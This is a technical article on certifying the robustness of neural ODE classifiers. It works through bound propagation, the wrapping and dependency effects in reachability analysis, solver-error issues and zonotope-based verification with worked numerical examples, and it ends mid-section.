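# Certifying the robustness of neural ODEs: why continuous-depth networks are harder to verify than stacked layers

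## Neural ODEs, robustness certificates and reachable sets

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a machine-learning model that computes its output by solving a differential equation. An ordinary neural network, here a stacked-layer network, sends its input through a fixed, finite sequence of layers. In a neural ODE a hidden state x(t), which is a vector of numbers, changes continuously over an artificial time t, and a neural network f supplies its rate of change:

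dx/dt = f(x(t)), with x(0) = the input.

The output of a neural ODE is its state at a final time T. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model as a continuous counterpart of very deep networks. Researchers have since applied it to time series, generative modelling, image classification and the control of physical systems.

A change to the input too small for a person to notice can make any kind of neural network switch from the right class to a wrong one. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change up to a stated size does this at a given input. Computer programs can produce such proofs for many stacked-layer networks. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026) observe in *TNODEV* that the tools for neural ODEs are much less mature. This is partly because of how a neural ODE computes its output.

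### From residual blocks to a differential equation

Many deep networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it: x_{k+1} = x_k + f_k(x_k). Anyone who has solved a differential equation by hand will recognise the form. Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme, advances the solution of dx/dt = f(x) by a step of length h with the rule

x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + h f(x(t)).

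An Euler step with h = 1 is a residual block. Chen and colleagues took the limit of smaller and more numerous steps, which gives a differential equation. The correspondence is only approximate, since a trained residual network has different weights in every block. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) gives a tight bound on the distance between the residual network and the neural ODE, and the bound does not shrink to zero with depth unless the blocks vary smoothly from one to the next.

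The flow Φ_t maps a starting state to the exact solution at time t. Almost no neural ODE has a closed-form flow, so an ODE solver approximates Φ_T in steps. A fixed-step solver uses equal steps. An adaptive solver computes each step with two methods of different accuracy, takes the difference between their results as an error estimate and uses it to set the step length. The number of times the solver evaluates f is a kind of implicit depth. In *Augmented Neural ODEs*, Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) report counts above 1,000 during training, which they compare to a residual network of 1,000 layers.

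A neural ODE involves two mathematical objects, the flow and the solver's approximation of it. A proof about one applies to the other only with a bound on the solver's error. Much of the disagreement between verification methods arises because some certify the flow and others certify the approximation.

Neural ODE image classifiers usually place the ODE block between ordinary layers. An encoder, often a few convolutional layers, turns the image into the starting state x(0), and the ODE block carries x(0) to x(T). A linear output layer then turns x(T) into one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Chen and colleagues built such a model for MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Their network downsampled the image twice and then applied an ODE block in place of six residual blocks. It misclassified 0.42% of the test images, against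 0.41% for the residual network. In *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) call any such sequence of ordinary layers and ODE blocks a general neural ODE.

### What a certificate asserts

A classifier that correctly assigns an input x₀ to class y is robust at x₀ for perturbation radius ε if it assigns y to every input x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel can change by up to ε independently, so the allowed inputs form a box. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the change is at most ε, so they form a ball. The margin of y over another class j is the score of y minus the score of j, and robustness means that all margins stay positive throughout the box or ball.

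An attack searches a set of allowed inputs for one that changes the network's classification. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the set, moves repeatedly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, and projects back into the set whenever it leaves. Finding such an input proves that the network is not robust on that set, but failing to find one does not prove that it is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small convolutional network and an image of an eight. At ε = 0.1, PGD with 200 iterations and 10 random restarts found no input that changed the class, but exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a two.

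Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under a specific attack. It is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because another attack might succeed where this one failed. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and have a proof covering the whole perturbation radius. The gap between the two consists of inputs on which neither the attack nor the proof succeeded. The upper bound may be especially loose for neural ODEs, because adaptive solvers can obscure the gradients that an attack follows. Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023) give this as a reason to want proofs in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*.

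A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe case safe. It is complete if, in addition, a failure to prove robustness always means that a counterexample exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that exact verification is NP-complete even for networks with at most four neurons per hidden layer and the ReLU activation, max(y, 0), so no known algorithm solves all cases in polynomial time. The paper extends this hardness result to discretised neural ODEs with a five-dimensional state. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify, according to the survey *SoK* (2020). *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take several hours on one input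 of a network with 300 neurons. Most methods for larger models are therefore sound but incomplete. They compute valid but possibly loose bounds, and return "unknown" when the bounds are too loose to prove robustness.

### Bounding a stacked-layer network

Interval bound propagation is the simplest of these methods. It encloses each layer's values in a box and computes each box from the previous one. For an affine layer Wx + b, an incoming box with centre μ and radius r gives a box with centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For an increasing activation such as ReLU, the method only evaluates the function at the two ends of each interval. The whole process takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

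A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show what the boxes lose. Let the input be (1, 1) and ε = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, so that x₁ and x₂ each range over [0, 2]. The hidden neurons compute

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then z₁ = ReLU(y₁) and z₂ = ReLU(y₂),

and the margin of the true class is m = z₁ − z₂ + 1.5. The affine rule gives y₁ ∈ [0, 4] and y₂ ∈ [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs, z₁ ∈ [0, 4] and z₂ ∈ [0, 2]. The smallest margin compatible with these intervals is 0 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the method cannot certify the input. But no input produces this worst case: z₁ = 0 requires x = (0, 0), while z₂ = 2 requires x = (2, 0). The boxes have dropped the information that both neurons depend on the same two inputs.

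Linear bound propagation keeps it. Two lines of work arrived at the method, the CROWN algorithm of Zhang and colleagues and the DeepPoly system of *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (2019). Each neuron gets a linear function above it and another below it, and the algorithm substitutes these functions backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's input remains. Affine layers are already linear. For a ReLU whose input lies in [l, u] there are three cases:

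- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and ReLU(y) = y.
- If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and ReLU(y) = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU has a kink inside the interval. The line u(y − l)/(u − l) joins its two end values and lies above it, and a line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below it.

In the example y₁ is never negative, so z₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. The interval of y₂ is [−2, 2], which gives the upper line z₂ ≤ ½(y₂ + 2) = ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1. Since z₂ enters the margin with a minus sign, its upper line yields a lower bound on m:

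m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1) + 1.5 = ½x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5.

The minimum of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Here that is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the margin stays positive and the input is certifiably robust.

The true minimum is 1.5, so even this bound gives something away. Branch and bound recovers the rest by splitting the problem on the sign of y₂. Where y₂ ≥ 0, the margin is exactly 2x₂ + 1.5; where y₂ ≤ 0, it is exactly x₁ + x₂ + 1.5. Neither falls below 1.5. If the constant in the margin were 0.5 in place of 1.5, the network would still be robust, but only the split would prove it:

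| Method | Lower bound, constant 1.5 | Lower bound, constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Linear bounds | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Linear bounds, split on the sign of y₂ | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so complete verification can still take exponential time. Linear bounds alone take little compute. Zhang and colleagues used them to certify inputs of a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute each on one processor core. Combining linear bounds with branch and bound is the current state of the art. α,β-CROWN, which does this, took first place in the July 2026 contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Intervals remain useful for certified training. Gowal and colleagues trained networks directly on the worst-case loss that the intervals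 allow and found that the weights adapt until the loose bounds become tight.

Many verification algorithms model a network in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network computes with rounded numbers, so a proof may not be sound for it. Ladner and colleagues had to tighten their contest rules because numerical details can change the verdict in borderline cases. For a neural ODE, the solver's approximation error adds another gap between the verified model and the deployed computation, and this gap could be much larger.

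### Reachable sets of a differential equation

To certify a neural ODE, a verifier must propagate a set of starting states through the flow. The reachable set at time t consists of all states Φ_t(x) with x in the input set. The reachable tube is the union of these sets over the interval from 0 to T. For the one-dimensional equation dx/dt = −x and starting states in [1, 2], the reachable set at T = 1 is roughly [0.37, 0.74], and the tube is roughly [0.37, 2]. A classifier's output depends only on the reachable set at T, but many methods also use the tube because they need bounds on f or its derivatives at every state that a trajectory passes through.

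For almost all neural ODEs, the reachable set cannot be computed exactly, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set of simple shape that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set. Suppose the property to prove in the small example is x(1) ≥ 0.35. The over-approximation [0.36, 0.75] proves it. The over-approximation [0.3, 0.8] is also sound but does not prove the property, because it contains states below 0.35 that no trajectory reaches, and the verifier cannot distinguish these spurious states from real violations.

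To verify a classifier, we first use interval or linear bounds to propagate the allowed inputs through the encoder, which gives a set of starting states. A reachability method then computes an enclosure of all the final states the ODE can reach from this set. Because the output layer is linear, the final states where the score of y exceeds the score of j form a half-space. The classifier is robust if the enclosure lies inside the half-spaces for all j ≠ y.

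Only the middle stage, the flow, is new, and it is the hard one to verify. A stacked layer is an explicit formula, so the verifier only has to bound it once. Because the flow has no such formula, the verifier has to advance in short time steps, bound the approximation error at each step, and carry the resulting overestimate into the next, where the dynamics may enlarge it. If the solver uses fixed steps, one can instead unroll it into a very deep stacked-layer network and bound that. This doesn't work with an adaptive solver, because different inputs in the same box lead to different step lengths, so there is no single network to unroll.

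### Trajectories that cannot cross

Differential equations also give a verifier a guarantee that stacked layers in general do not, which is that trajectories with different starting points never meet. This holds if f has a Lipschitz constant C, meaning that ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ C‖a − b‖ for all states a and b. Every network with finite weights and tanh or ReLU activations has one, and Picard's theorem then gives exactly one solution through each starting state. If two trajectories met at some time s, the unique solution backwards from the meeting point would have to arrive at both starting points, which is impossible.

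The flow is therefore one-to-one, and it has an inverse, which is the same equation run backwards. It is also continuous in both directions, by Gronwall's inequality:

‖Φ_t(x + δ) − Φ_t(x)‖ ≤ e^{Ct} ‖δ‖.

This bound is already a crude robustness certificate, but it is seldom useful. For C = 5 and T = 1, it allows a perturbation to grow by a factor of 148. It gives the same factor for dx/dt = 5x, which stretches distances by that much, and for dx/dt = −5x, which shrinks them by that much.

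A homeomorphism is a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse, and it takes the boundary of a compact set onto the boundary of its image and the interior onto the interior. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to save work by propagating only the boundary of the input set. In classification, the outputs for which class y scores highest form a convex region, an intersection of half-spaces. Every interior point of the reachable set lies on a segment between two of its boundary points, so if the boundary is inside the convex region, the whole reachable set is too. In one dimension the saving is large, since two trajectories, one from each end of the interval, determine the reachable set. In d dimensions the boundary of a box consists of 2d faces of dimension d − 1. The verifier still has to enclose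 sets of nearly full dimension, but these sets are thinner, so their enclosures loosen less during propagation.

Trajectories of the exact flow cannot cross, but a coarse solver can break this property. Dupont and colleagues point out that no one-dimensional flow can send −1 to 1 and 1 to −1, because the two trajectories would have to cross. An Euler step with f(x) = −2x and step size h = 1 does swap them, since x + h f(x) = −x. The exact solution shrinks both points towards zero and keeps their order. Euler steps with hC < 1, where C is the Lipschitz constant of f, avoid this problem because they cannot send two different points to the same place.

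Using a flow limits what the model can represent. Dupont and colleagues prove that a flow followed by a linear layer cannot separate a ball from a shell that surrounds it, because the inner points would have to pass through the outer ones. Their augmented neural ODE adds extra coordinates to the state, starting at zero, so that the inner points can get out without crossing the shell. This raised test accuracy from 96.4% to 98.2% on MNIST and from 53.7% to 60.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. However, a set of inputs padded with zeros is flat in the larger space and has no interior, so every point is a boundary point and a boundary method cannot skip any of them.

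## A two-dimensional rotation: how sound bounds grow with time

For a small linear differential equation, the exact reachable set is easy to find on paper, so any excess in a verifier's answer must come from the method. Take

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x.

By time t, the flow has rotated the plane about the origin by t radians. At T = 2π every state is back where it started, so the reachable set of a box is the box itself, and a perturbation of 0.05 at the start is still 0.05 at the end. A neural ODE that ran these dynamics to T = 2π would be exactly as robust as a model that copies its input.

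Now suppose that a verifier works with boxes. It advances in N equal steps of length h = 2π/N and encloses the result of each step in a new box with sides parallel to the axes. To keep other errors out of the picture, let it compute each rotation exactly. The new x-coordinate is x cos h − y sin h, so a square of width w becomes a tilted square, and the smallest box around that has width

w (|cos h| + |sin h|).

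The corners of the new box lie outside the tilted square. No trajectory from the starting set reaches them, but the next step has to carry them along as if one did. This is the wrapping effect, and over a full turn it multiplies the width by (|cos h| + |sin h|)^N:

| Steps per turn | Growth per step | Growth over the full turn |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.414 | 16 |
| 16 | 1.307 | 72 |
| 32 | 1.176 | 178 |
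| 1,000 | 1.006 | 515 |
| limit | – | e^(2π) ≈ 535 |

Four steps add no excess width because a quarter turn maps the square onto another square with upright sides. Beyond that, shorter steps make the bound looser. Each step adds less excess, but there are more of them. The width grows by a factor of about 1 + h per step, so the total growth factor tends to e^(2π) as h shrinks. In this limit the width obeys dw/dt = w because the spread in y always adds to the spread in x and vice versa, whereas in the true flow the two balance.

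For a classifier, this growth decides whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the starting state is (1, 0) with ε = 0.05 in each coordinate, and the classification is correct when the final x is positive. The true final x is at least 0.95. With eight steps, the computed box has half-width 0.8, so x ≥ 0.2 and the proof succeeds. With sixteen steps, the half-width is 3.6, so the box includes negative x and the verifier has to return "unknown".

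### Boxes that turn with the flow

Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, credit Ramon Moore with first observing the wrapping effect, in 1965, and the rotation is his example. Numerical analysts have worked on remedies ever since. If each step applies a matrix A, re-boxing after each of N steps turns a vector of widths w into |A|^N w, by the interval rule for affine layers. The tightest box around the final set has widths |A^N| w. In the rotation, A^N is the identity, so all the growth in the widths comes from taking absolute values at every step instead of once at the end.

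The parallelepiped method postpones them. It stores the set as a matrix times a box, and at each step it multiplies the matrix and leaves the box unchanged. Only the small new truncation and rounding errors from each step still need wrapping. Zonotopes also rotate without loss. The parallelepiped method does badly when the flow stretches some directions more than others. The edges then lean towards the direction of fastest growth, the parallelepiped flattens, and fitting even a tiny error box into it produces long spikes at the corners. Neher and colleagues call breakdown "a rule rather than an exception" for this method. A classifier that pulls classes apart along a few directions presumably stretches the set unevenly in this way. Rudolf Lohner's QR method instead encloses the parallelepiped in a rotated rectangle lined up with its longest edge. This adds some excess at every step, but the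 shape cannot degenerate.

Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes also helps, but it can take a great many boxes. Eight steps per turn multiply every width by 16, so final boxes of width 0.02 require starting boxes of width 0.00125. A starting square of width 0.1 contains 6,400 of these, and a ten-dimensional cube of the same width would contain about 10^19. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, combined both remedies on Moore's rotation. Their algorithm covers the final set with boxes that extend at most a chosen tolerance beyond it. With plain re-boxing, the algorithm needed more and more boxes as the square turned, but with Lohner's representation it needed 85 at each of nine times from the start to the full turn.

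A turning frame cannot remove the excess caused by a curved reachable set. Zhang and Yap also treat the equation dx/dt = 0, dy/dt = x², started on the segment −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = 0. At t = 1 the reachable set is an arc of the parabola y = x². A convex set that contains both ends of the arc must also contain their midpoint (0, 1), which is about 0.62 from the nearest reachable state in the ℓ∞ norm. Any convex enclosure, such as a box or parallelepiped, therefore has this excess, even if the verifier computes the flow exactly. Zhang and Yap instead follow the arc with many small boxes, using 213 for a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 for a tolerance of 0.02.

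How much this matters for neural ODEs is disputed. *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani et al., 2020) argues that the wrapping effect keeps deterministic reachability methods out of practical use. That seems too strong, since the paper's own comparison of eleven deterministic techniques marks four as free of the effect.

### A shrinking interval that seems to grow

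The bounds on the rotation lose precision only because of the box's shape, since x and y each occur once in the formula for a new coordinate. The equation dx/dt = −x shows a different kind of loss. Its state is a single number, so an interval can represent the set of states exactly and no wrapping occurs. The true flow multiplies the width of every interval by e^(−t).

An Euler step computes x − hx. Suppose x lies in [a, b] and the verifier evaluates this expression with interval arithmetic, one operation at a time. It gets

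[a, b] − h[a, b] = [a − hb, b − ha],

which has width (1 + h)(b − a). The lower end combines the smallest x with the largest x, as though the two occurrences of x could take different values. This is the dependency problem. Over unit time the widths grow by (1 + 1/N)^N, which tends to e, while the true width shrinks by the same factor. Starting from [1, 2], the computed interval at T = 1 approaches [−0.81, 1.91] with very short steps, against a true [0.37, 0.74]. It contains negative states, although no trajectory can cross the resting point at zero. The ratio between computed and true width is e^(2T), so at T = 5 it already exceeds 22,000.

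Here the cure is to write (1 − h)x, in which x occurs once. Neher and colleagues give an equally small example: interval arithmetic on x/(1 + x) with x in [1, 2] yields [1/3, 1], but the same function written as 1 − 1/(1 + x) yields its exact range, [1/2, 2/3]. No such rewriting exists for a neural ODE, whose step x + h f(x) contains the state once outside the network and many times inside it. A verifier can use a centred form instead. With c the centre of the box and f differentiable, every x in the box satisfies

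x + h f(x) = c + h f(c) + (I + hJ)(x − c),

for some matrix J within the range of the Jacobian of f, its matrix of partial derivatives, over the box. The cancellation now happens inside I + hJ. For the decay equation J is −1, and the factor 1 − h reappears. For a network the verifier has to bound J by intervals, and the wider the box, the wider these intervals and the weaker the cancellation.

Moore's original algorithm, the direct method, adds the interval for the change in state to the interval for the old state. Neher and colleagues point out that the interval widths can therefore only grow, even when all trajectories converge. This is a problem for neural ODEs because models with converging trajectories are the kind one would hope to certify.

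### Enclosing a step before computing it

So far the steps have ignored the difference between an Euler step and the flow. Taylor's theorem gives that difference exactly, coordinate by coordinate:

x(t + h) = x(t) + h f(x(t)) + (h²/2) x″(s), for some time s between t and t + h.

The last term is the truncation error. The second derivative x″ equals J(x) f(x), so to bound it the verifier needs an enclosure of the reachable tube over the step. But to compute that enclosure, the verifier needs a bound on the truncation error, so the argument seems circular. The interval method in TNODEV has the same problem over the whole time span. It needs a tube before it can bound the Jacobian, and Sayed and colleagues take that tube from CORA, a general reachability toolbox.

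The way out is to guess a region and then check the guess. Let E be the box at the start of the step and F a candidate box. If

E + [0, h] · f(F) ⊆ F,

then every trajectory that starts in E stays in F for the whole step. The proof uses Picard iteration, the construction behind the existence theorem for differential equations. It starts from a constant path and repeatedly replaces a path x(t) by x(0) + ∫ f(x(s)) ds. If a path lies in F, its velocities lie in f(F), and the inclusion puts the new path in F as well. The iterates converge to the true solution, so that lies in F too. Such a box F is an a priori enclosure. It may be loose, because it serves only to bound the error term.

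The decay equation shows both stages. Let E = [1, 2] and h = 0.1, and take E itself as the initial guess. The left side is [1, 2] + [0, 0.1]·[−2, −1] = [0.8, 2], which does not fit into [1, 2]. Take [0.8, 2] as the next guess. The left side is [0.8, 2] again, so the test succeeds. Since x″ = x for this equation, the truncation error lies in 0.005 · [0.8, 2] = [0.004, 0.01], and the state after the step lies in

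0.9 · [1, 2] + [0.004, 0.01] = [0.904, 1.81].

The exact interval, to four digits, is [0.9048, 1.810]. A crude enclosure for the step has led to a tight one for its end.

The test also limits the step length. In this example, no interval F passes when h ≥ 1, however wide it is, even though every solution exists for all time and moves towards zero. More generally, if f has Lipschitz constant C in the ℓ∞ norm and the verifier can compute the range of f exactly, some box passes whenever hC < 1. For C = 5 and T = 1, meeting this condition takes more than five steps, and loose bounds on the network require even shorter steps. Neher and colleagues call the restriction severe because it limits the whole method to Euler's step size, even if the second stage uses a far more accurate Taylor polynomial. Zhang and Yap use a version of the test with higher derivatives, which can allow longer steps, and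 halve h until the test succeeds. Their implementation uses 20 terms, so f must have that many derivatives. A tanh network meets this requirement, but a ReLU network lacks even a first derivative at its kinks.

Shortening the step does not always help, since *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (2016) notes that with machine numbers the test may fail even at the smallest step size. Its example is the Lorenz system, a chaotic equation with three variables. The enclosures from CAPD, a library that implements Lohner's algorithm, blew up after 25 time units. Some of that growth is real because chaotic trajectories separate exponentially, so no choice of set representation could remove it.

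### What stacked layers share

Wrapping and dependency also occur outside differential equations. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) studies the repeated multiplication of a vector by a fixed matrix A. The true iterates converge when the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Whether the boxes converge depends instead on the spectral radius of |A|, the matrix of absolute values of A's entries, and they diverge when it is above 1.

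The small ReLU network of the previous section already showed this effect. Its hidden neurons computed x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which together turn the input by 45 degrees, reflect it and stretch it. This mapped the square of inputs to a diamond, and the box around the diamond had twice the diamond's area. Eight linear layers that each turned the state by 45 degrees would widen a box by a factor of 16, the same as eight steps of the rotation. A residual block x + f(x) has the same dependency problem as an Euler step. Linear bound propagation reduces both kinds of overestimation, in an unrolled solver as well as in ordinary layers.

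Ordinary layers, however, have no truncation error, and since nothing happens between them, the verifier needs no a priori enclosure. The architecture also fixes the number of layers, whereas a verifier of the flow has to choose the number of steps. If the steps are too long, the enclosure test fails or the truncation error dominates the result. If they are short, a method that re-boxes does so more often, and the rotation shows that the resulting excess need not vanish as h goes to zero.

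### The exact flow or the solver's output

These extra difficulties depend on whether the certificate covers the exact flow, the output of a fixed-step solver or the output of an adaptive solver. These three can give different results for the same input.

Euler's method on the rotation multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + h²) at each step, so the computed points spiral outwards instead of staying on a circle. After one turn of 100 steps, they are about 22% too far out. Suppose the output layer chooses class A when the final x is at most 1.1, and the inputs again form the box of half-width 0.05 around (1, 0). Under the exact flow, the final x is at most 1.05, which proves class A for the whole box. The 100-step computation takes the centre of the box to x ≈ 1.22 and chooses the other class. The proof is correct for the exact flow, but it does not apply to a network deployed with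 this solver.

A certificate for the fixed-step computation avoids the mismatch. The solver's formula is then the model itself, so the proof doesn't need to account for truncation error or use a priori enclosures. It must still cover the unrolled network, which can be very deep. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method evaluates the network f four times per step, so 20 steps contain 80 copies of f. The certificate also holds only for that method and that step length. Halving the step later to gain accuracy creates a different model that needs a new proof.

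An adaptive solver can take different numbers of steps for two nearby inputs, so the computed output can jump where the flow is continuous. A proof about this computation has to cover every step sequence that can occur in the input set. The solver's tolerance controls only an estimate of the error, and Neher and colleagues warn that such estimates are sometimes unreliable, so the tolerance can't replace a proof.

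A rigorous error bound can connect a proof about the flow to either kind of solver. If the computed final state differs from the exact one by at most δ in each coordinate, a linear margin with coefficients v changes by at most δ times the sum of the |v_i|. The predicted class stays the same if the proven margin is larger than that. In the Euler example, δ is about 0.23 over the box, so the proof would still hold for the computed state if the threshold were 1.5 instead of 1.1. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot, in *Validated Explicit and Implicit Runge-Kutta Methods*, show how to bound the error of a single step for any Runge–Kutta method. To get δ, a verifier must also bound how much the dynamics enlarge each step's error by time T, and Gronwall's factor e^(CT) may make δ too large to be useful.

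TNODEV is aimed at the exact flow, but it computes its final interval by integrating the lower and upper bounds with an ordinary numerical solver. A strict proof about the flow must therefore also bound that solver's error.

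## Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes on nonlinear neural ODEs

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues present their tool, NNVODE, as the first deterministic verifier for general neural ODEs. Earlier work on neural ODEs had used sampling, which gives enclosures that hold only with a stated probability. NNVODE processes a model's layers and ODE blocks in order, using the output set of each as the input set of the next. It has its own methods for ordinary layers and for ODE blocks without activation functions. For nonlinear blocks it calls CORA, the reachability toolbox that also computes TNODEV's tubes. The activations in these blocks must have continuous derivatives, which allows tanh and sigmoid but rules out ReLU.

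CORA encloses the exact flow, so it has to bound the truncation error over each step and carry the result forward without too much wrapping. How well it does this depends largely on how it represents sets. CORA's *Manual*, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, lists eleven basic set representations, and NNVODE uses two of them, zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes, for nonlinear blocks.

### Sets built from line segments

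A zonotope in n dimensions has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_l, its generators:

Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + α_l g_l : every α_i between −1 and 1 }.

The numbers α_i are the factors. Each generator contributes a line segment, and the zonotope is the sum of these segments. A box is a zonotope with n generators, one along each axis. In the plane, the box is a rectangle, and adding a third generator turns it into a hexagon.

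A linear map A takes Z to the zonotope with centre Ac and generators Ag₁, …, Ag_l, with no excess. This is why a zonotope avoids the growth in the rotation example, where re-boxing multiplied the widths by up to 535. The sum of two zonotopes has the generators of both. Storing a zonotope by its generators is also compact. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, note that a zonotope with l generators in n dimensions can have as many half-spaces as there are ways to choose n − 1 of the generators. With 200 generators in ten dimensions, that is about 10^15 half-spaces, too many to list in practice, while the generators take only 2,000 numbers.

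### One step, with numbers

A nonlinear f does not map zonotopes to zonotopes. CORA's basic method replaces f by a linear function and treats the difference as a bounded error. Althoff (2015), in *Unifying Control and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, calls this on-the-fly linearisation because the method chooses a new linear function as the set moves.

The one-neuron nonlinear neural ODE dx/dt = −tanh x shows how a step works. The initial set is [0.8, 1.2], a zonotope with centre 1 and a single generator 0.2, and the step size is h = 0.1. The exact solution, sinh x(t) = e^(−t) sinh x(0), provides a check on the result.

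1. **Linearise.** At the centre c, write f(x) = f(c) + A(x − c) + L, where A is the Jacobian at c and L is the remainder. Here f(1) = −0.762 and A = −0.420.
2. **Propagate the linear part.** The flow of du/dt = Au over a step is the matrix exponential e^(Ah) = I + Ah + (Ah)²/2 + …, and CORA applies it to every generator. Here e^(Ah) = 0.959, so the generator shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1918. The constant term f(c) moves the centre from 1 to 0.9254.
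3. **Bound the remainder.** By Taylor's theorem, L = ½ f″(ξ)(x − c)² for some ξ between c and x. The bound has to hold throughout the step, so it needs an enclosure of the tube. The interval [0.71, 1.2] passes the inclusion test of the previous section, and its points lie within 0.29 of c. For positive x, f″ lies between 0 and 0.77. Hence L lies between 0 and ½ · 0.77 · 0.29² ≈ 0.032.
4. **Add the error.** Over the step, a remainder of this size moves the final state by between 0 and 0.0032. The centre shifts by half of that, and the other half becomes a new generator of length 0.0016.
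5. **Reduce.** If the zonotope now has too many generators, CORA replaces some of them by fewer, larger ones.

The computed interval is [0.734, 1.120], about 1% wider than the exact interval of [0.735, 1.118]. The set also gets narrower, as it should, which is impossible with Moore's direct method.

The third stage is the weak point. The remainder grows with the square of the set's size, so the excess from one step increases the error in the next. If the linear part multiplies the half-width r by a factor a < 1 in every step and the remainder adds br², the computed set shrinks only while r is below (1 − a)/b. For a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, this threshold is 0.2. A starting half-width of 0.19 shrinks toward zero, while one of 0.21 grows without limit, even if every true trajectory converges. This model greatly simplifies what happens in many dimensions, but it explains why enclosures from these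 methods often look excellent for a while and then become extremely large within a few steps.

### Too many generators

In n dimensions, each step can add as many as n new generators, one for the error in each coordinate. A model with four states could have 404 generators after 100 steps. Every later step takes more computation as this number grows, so the user limits it, usually by capping the zonotope's order, which is the number of generators divided by n.

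The standard reduction, which goes back to Antoine Girard, selects the generators that a box can replace without enlarging the set much, mostly the short ones and those nearly parallel to an axis. It encloses their sum in a box and keeps the other generators. This re-boxes a small part of the set instead of all of it, and the larger that part is, the more of the wrapping effect returns. For example, the generators (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) form a diamond, and the box around it has twice the area.

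### Zonotopes that bend

Every zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre. The flow of a nonlinear network can bend a box into a shape that is neither. A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of the factors:

P = { c + Σ_i (α₁^{e_{1i}} · … · α_p^{e_{pi}}) g_i + Σ_j β_j q_j : every α_k and β_j between −1 and 1 }.

The exponents e_{ki} are whole numbers. The α_k are called dependent factors because one α_k can appear in the terms of many generators. The β_j are independent factors, and each scales only one generator, as in an ordinary zonotope. Kochdumper and Althoff keep both kinds because computations with the dependent part are exact but slow, while those with the independent part are fast but often over-approximate the result.

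The equation dx/dt = 0, dy/dt = x² from the previous section shows what the powers achieve. It starts on the segment −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = 0, which is the set of points (α, 0). At t = 1 the reachable set is the parabolic arc

{ α(1, 0) + α²(0, 1) : −1 ≤ α ≤ 1 },

a polynomial zonotope with one factor and two generators. It is exact, where a cover by boxes needed 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3. The linearisation method does badly here. At the centre (0, 0) the Jacobian is zero, so all the motion ends up in the remainder, and the result is the full rectangle [−1, 1] × [0, 1].

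The bend in the final set matters even though a classifier tests only linear margins, for which the set's convex hull would be enough. Suppose the margin is y − x + 0.4. On the arc it equals α² − α + 0.4, which is never below 0.15, so the classification is robust. The rectangle, however, contains the corner (1, 0), where the margin is −0.6, so the zonotope proof fails. The minimum of the polynomial is easy to find with basic calculus when there is one factor, but with dozens of factors finding it exactly is itself a hard problem, and the verifier has to use a lower bound instead.

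CORA follows a curved set through a step by keeping the second-order terms of the Taylor expansion as well as the linear ones. It multiplies out the factors, stores the products as new dependent generators, and encloses only the third-order remainder in a box. Storing these products can use up memory quickly. An earlier format stored a generator for every combination of factors up to a chosen degree, and Kochdumper and Althoff calculate that 20 factors at degree 10 require 30,045,015 generators. Their sparse format stores only the combinations that occur, so it needs just one generator for their example, a single product of 20 factors.

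### What grows with the number of states

No part of the step grows exponentially with the number of states n unless the verifier splits the set, but several parts still grow fast enough to matter.

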